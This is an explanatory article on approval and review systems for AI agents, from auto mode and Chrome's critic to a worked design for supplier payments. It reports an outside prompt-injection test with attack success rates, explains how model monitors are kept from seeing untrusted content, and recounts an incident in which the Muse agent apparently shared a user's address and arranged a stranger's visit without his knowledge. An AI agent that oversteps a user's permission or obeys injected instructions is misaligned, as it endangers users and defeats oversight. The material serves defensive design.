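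A person may not have read every "manually approved" command, because many users had rules that approved commands automatically. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. The figures therefore compare auto mode with manual approval as people actually use it, and may be weak evidence about careful review.

The two companies' figures can't be ranked against each other. OpenAI's reviewer denied 1% of the requests it received but only 0.07% of all actions, so the denial rate depends on whether a company counts all actions or only those sent to the reviewer. Each company also chose its own test cases and decided which actions counted as bad.

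In one outside test of both products, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using instructions hidden in material the agent read. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the latest Claude models and 19.03% for Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The test mostly compares the underlying models, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

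### Chrome's critic and the options in agent frameworks

Chrome's evaluator receives even less information than Anthropic's. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one Gemini model that plans the next step on a website and a second, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether the step serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the untrusted web content. This prevents text on a page from influencing it directly, but the critic may also lack a detail it needs.

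If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner. Google calls this a veto, but it works as a revise verdict because the planner can then propose a new version. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. Parker doesn't say how many failures this takes or give error rates for the critic.

Separate checks involve the user regardless of what the critic decides. Chrome has a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Before making a payment or sending a message, the agent is meant to ask for permission or have the user complete the last step.

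Developers who build their own agents often take the approval step from a framework, a library of ready-made components. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes four ways a reviewer can respond to a paused action: approve it, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer the agent's question. The developer chooses which responses each tool allows, and the software saves the agent's state so the agent can stay paused until the reviewer responds. If several actions are waiting, each needs its own decision.

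Rejecting an action with feedback is a request to revise it, but a developer who also wants a final veto, a second reviewer for edits or a limit on revisions has to define those rules.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar choice in its Bedrock service. The simpler option shows the user the name and input values of the function the agent proposes to call, and asks for a yes or no. The other returns the whole call to the deploying company's application, which can validate, change or reject it. In both cases, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the application has to handle timeouts, so its developer needs to decide what happens when nobody responds.

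### How personal agents ask for approval

The personal agents released in autumn 2026 brought approval prompts to people who have never written code. Before sending an email or buying something, Meta's Muse shows the user the action and waits for approval. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs fresh approval, but for other tasks the user can let Muse act without asking and choose how long the permission lasts. Muse's contact with the outside world also passes through a separate component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, as Sheasha explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026).

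A few weeks after the launch, a user named Matt Robb reported that Muse had negotiated the sale of his keyboard, given the buyer his address and arranged an evening pickup without his knowledge. The buyer came to the building. Meta was still investigating when Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one Robb had already given. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* identifies the likely problem as the gap between permitting a task and approving each action within it. Someone who asks an agent to handle a sale may expect it to negotiate the price but not to arrange for a stranger to come to their home.

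Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI product leader, the company had been criticized because its personal agents, called dots, constantly asked for permission under their cautious early settings. By December, OpenAI promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots would ask less often for permission the user had already given.

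Users can write their own rules to loosen or tighten approvals, but they can't change one limit. When a dot does research that nobody requested, its tools can read information and save notes but can't send messages or change anything in connected apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. A fixed rule is sensible here because the user may not know that the dot is working.

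For purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, the user sees the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint check, which creates a record of the approval. The check shows who approved the purchase, but not whether they read the details. It also doesn't cover approved purchases that a dot makes with cards saved on a shop's website, so Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends one rule for all spending and notes that a budget isn't permission to spend.

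OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet*. The user would then exercise judgement when writing the approval rule, and a badly written rule could allow many bad purchases.

### Official guidance and risk tiers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance specifically for agents. It advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary of the January 2026 version, adds that approval requests should be easy to understand and give the context.

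One measure for the audits is how often people override the agent, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. Neither a low override rate nor the 97% approval rate in Claude Code shows by itself whether people are reading what they approve.

AWS turns similar advice into a design. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers:

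| Tier | Actions | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent acts |
| Notify | Medium risk | The agent acts, and an operator knows about it |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person |

AWS's security guidance is stricter, requiring one reviewer even for low-risk changes to data, so a company following both documents has to choose between them on this point. That guidance also warns against giving a language model the final say on an action's tier if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent; fixed logic should decide instead. If no reviewer responds, the request should go to someone else or default to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. Standing permissions should cover a narrow, specific operation, and riskier operations should require reconfirmation or be excluded.

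AWS wants reviewers to receive the agent's reasoning, whereas Anthropic withholds such reasoning from its classifier. A person may need an explanation to understand a long task, but the company can at least separate the agent's claims from what it can confirm in other records.

Anthropic uses tiers of human review for changes to Claude Code, most of which Claude writes. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026), a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post, explains that a classifier rates each change as low, medium or high risk, and the change then needs zero, one or two human approvals respectively. All changes also go through automated tests and model reviews. From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to undo fell by over 40%. Better models could explain some of that fall. Most mistakes in software are also reversible, unlike a wrong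 payment.

### A complete design for the supplier payment

Suppose a company makes 1,000 supplier payments a month, 20 of them to accounts that have changed. An AI agent can read invoices and draft payments, but only separate payment software holds the bank login. Fixed rules divide the payments into two groups. A payment to a known account can go out once it passes the rules and a model's review, and a manager gets a daily list. A payment to a changed account, or one above a set amount, also needs the manager's approval.

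| Part | Its job | If it doesn't respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | Set the risk group, block duplicates, and look in the phone system's log for a call to the supplier's old number | Hold the payment |
| Accounts clerk | Phone the supplier and record the answer | Hold, and pass the call to a colleague |
| Model evaluator | Compare the payment with the order, the delivery record and the policy, and name any fault with its evidence | Send the payment to the manager, marked "no model review" |
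| Manager | Decide whether paying is wise, and approve one exact amount, account and date | Pass it to a deputy after four working hours; if the deputy is silent too, hold |
| Payment software | Rerun the rules and pay only the approved version | Hold, and alert the clerk |

Silence never counts as approval. The reviewing model comes from a different developer than the agent and doesn't see the agent's explanation. The manager records her own view before seeing the model's verdict and any earlier versions of the proposed action, and then she decides.

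The agent gets two revisions. If the third version fails, or if the agent resubmits a payment without new evidence, the case goes to the manager. After a veto, the agent can't draft another payment for that invoice until a person reopens the case.

The £48,000 invoice might go through like this:

1. The agent proposes paying £48,000 to the new account. The rules find no phone call and return the proposal within seconds.
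2. The clerk phones the old number, and the supplier confirms the account. The agent resubmits with the call record, and the rules pass it. The model then finds that the warehouse recorded half the goods as broken, and returns the proposal with that record attached.
3. The agent proposes £24,000, with the rest on hold until the supplier replaces the goods. The rules and the model pass this version. The manager approves it, and the payment software checks it once more and pays.

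The company also needs records that can reveal both kinds of error:

| Record | What it helps to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Every version, with each verdict, reason, evaluator and time | Whether revisions repair or damage proposals, and how long they take |
| The documents each evaluator saw | Whether a mistake came from missing information or poor judgement |
| Complaints, recalled payments and duplicates over the next 90 days | False approvals that come to light |
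| A random 5% of approved routine payments, investigated beyond the file | False approvals that nobody noticed |
| A follow-up on every veto and every payment left on hold | False rejections |
| Occasional false invoices that the payment software is set never to pay | Whether the manager still reads what she approves |

GitHub's prices for code review give a rough idea of what the model would cost. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub's cheapest service uses four AI reviewers and a vote. It takes about four minutes and costs $0.19 per review at the median, and GitHub estimates that it catches 57% of issues. The most thorough service uses eight reviewers and another model that checks their findings. It takes 12 minutes, costs $7.90 and catches an estimated 67%. Paying about 40 times as much for ten extra percentage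 points is a poor deal for a small routine payment but a good one for a payment of £48,000.

The extra checking model also suits payments better than a vote, because a vote can discard a fault that only one reviewer found. GitHub's checker can read files outside the proposed change, much as the payment evaluator reads the warehouse's record.

At those prices, using the cheap service for 980 routine payments and the thorough one for the other 20 would cost about $344 a month. Staff time is the larger expense. Twenty phone calls at £20 each cost £400. The manager needs a little over three hours if each decision takes ten minutes, and investigating 49 routine payments for 15 minutes each takes more than 12 hours.

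The company could cut that sample to 20 payments a month, or five hours. If a year's sample contained no errors, the company could then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.2% of routine payments were wrong, compared with 0.5% for the larger sample. The larger sample is probably worth the time in the first year, while nobody knows how well the agent and the model perform.

Routine payments would wait a few minutes for the model. Payments to changed accounts could take a day or more, depending on how soon the supplier answers the phone and the manager gets to the case. She gets about one such payment per working day, so she has time to read each one properly. On the £48,000 invoice, a late answer might lose the company its £200 early-payment discount.
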